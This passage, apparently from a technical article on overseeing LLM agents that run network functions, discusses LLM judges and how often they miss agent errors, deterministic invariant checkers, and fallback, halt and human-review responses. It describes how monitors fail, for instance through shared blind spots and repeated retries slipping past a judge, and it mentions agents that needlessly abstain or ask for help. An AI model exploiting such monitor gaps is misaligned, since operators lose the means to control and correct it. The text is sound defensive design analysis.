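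Errors are much rarer in the 10,000-decision example than in the benchmark, so the benchmark result doesn't apply directly. But if a judge mislabelled 18.4% of both right and wrong decisions, it would catch 82 of the 100 errors, miss 18 and raise about 1,820 false alarms. A judge biased towards labelling decisions correct would raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors.

A live judge would also have less information, because it would see only what came before the packet it has to approve. The judges in the benchmark saw the whole run, including what happened after each step, although the prompt told them to ignore hindsight.

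Training can help. After reinforcement learning on 800 of the runs, one model's accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. But the data set has five runs of each of 200 tasks, so the model may have seen some of the test tasks in training.

A judge may also miss the agent's errors because it makes the same ones. In Li and Hai's experiments on voting, the same model made nearly the same errors each time, so using one model as both agent and judge may add little protection. The judge's own model call also adds to the delay.

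### What a deterministic check can prove

In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) proves that agents can't break the rules, whatever they propose. This is the strongest formal case for deterministic checks like Smart-TCP's rule checker.

In Sterling's Agentic Redux design, each agent sees only part of the system's state and can't change any of it. It sends proposals to a central program that sees the whole state. Sterling calls this program a meta-agent, but ordinary code can do its job, which is to run a checklist of invariants.

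Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase fits the budget, so if the agents checked separately, they could spend $105,000 in total. The central program receives both proposals, so it approves the first and rejects the second. Two agents that reserve 45 and 60 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link could cause the same problem.

The proof starts from a state that satisfies every invariant. The central program accepts a change only if the new state also satisfies them, so every state the system can reach does, even if a model hallucinates or an attacker controls an agent. A second theorem shows that every decision by the central program adds exactly one log entry, that entries for refusals include the reason, and that nobody can alter an entry later. An auditor therefore doesn't have to rely on the agents' own accounts.

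These guarantees depend on the rules. In Sterling's method, a human expert writes an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and roles in a field. A language model then derives the invariants and turns them into code. If the model leaves one out, the system will enforce all the others but still allow the action that the missing one would have blocked. Sterling suggests that a person check every stage of a typical case for forbidden changes that no invariant would block.

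The recorded state also has to be accurate. In one of Sterling's examples, an insurer covers three detailed drug tests in 90 days for patients abstinent for more than 90 days, but only one every seven days after a relapse. A patient has a detailed test on March 23 and relapses on March 26. A second detailed test on March 26 isn't covered, but a check that still uses the patient's old status will approve it. The central program avoids this mistake only if someone has recorded the relapse.

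Sterling relies on the surrounding software to record outside events accurately. On a network, most of the important inputs are outside events, such as radio measurements, arriving packets and failed links. A check can also guarantee only what the software controls. It can keep a throughput cap below 100 Mbps, but it can't guarantee that a camera will get 30 Mbps, because that also depends on the radio channel.

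An action can follow every rule and still be a mistake. The budget check would approve $45,000 for something nobody needs, and a network check might approve a permitted but badly timed change. The theorem covers only safety, so a program that rejected every proposal would satisfy it. Sterling also lets human supervisors approve changes that break invariants, and recommends an extra layer of monitoring because real software has bugs.

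Sending every decision through one central program could slow a large network down, but Sterling's design lets local software enforce rules that concern only one agent's part of the system. For example, a base station could check its own power limits and leave only the rules about shared resources to the central program.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to a rejected answer is to ask the model again. This works if errors are random, but with sampling off the model will usually repeat its answer, so the new prompt should include the reason for the rejection. Retries also give wrong answers more chances to get past the judge. If a model always gets a certain step wrong and the judge misses 10% of wrong answers at random, the chance that one gets through is 10% on the first attempt and 41% within five attempts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie,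 2026) lists unlimited retries as a failure in itself, along with calling for help too late.

A deterministic fallback is faster and more predictable. The software could hand a TCP step to an ordinary TCP program, or restore a controller setting known to be stable. In the 10,000-decision example, the fallback would replace 198 correct decisions, which does little harm if its choices are nearly as good. But the fallback has to suit the current situation, and the last approved action, for example, may be wrong once the radio channel has changed.

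Halting an agent is safe only if the delay does no harm. A planned router change can usually wait until morning. But if a TCP agent stops acknowledging data, the other machine resends it and eventually gives up, and if a radio scheduler stops, all its users lose their connection. In these two cases, halting should mean taking control away from the model while ordinary code keeps the service running.

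A person can weigh circumstances that no rule covers, but only in a slow loop like RAN Guardian's. An agent making one decision per second would produce the example's 288 alarms in under three hours, or one every 35 seconds. In a fast loop, the software can apply a fallback immediately and let a person review the alarms later. Actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a configuration, should wait for approval if the service can continue without them.

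Pan and colleagues count a system as reliable when it recognises that its reasoning is unsupported and abstains or asks a person. That makes sense when the system has good reason to do so, but an operator also has to count unnecessary abstentions and requests for help. Otherwise, an agent that always asked for help would look perfectly reliable.

They also recommend that separate software, which the agent can't override, enforce the limits on its actions, and that operators retest the affected parts after any change to the model, prompt or tools. A detector that caught 90% of the old model's errors may catch a much smaller share of the new model's, even if the new model makes fewer errors overall.
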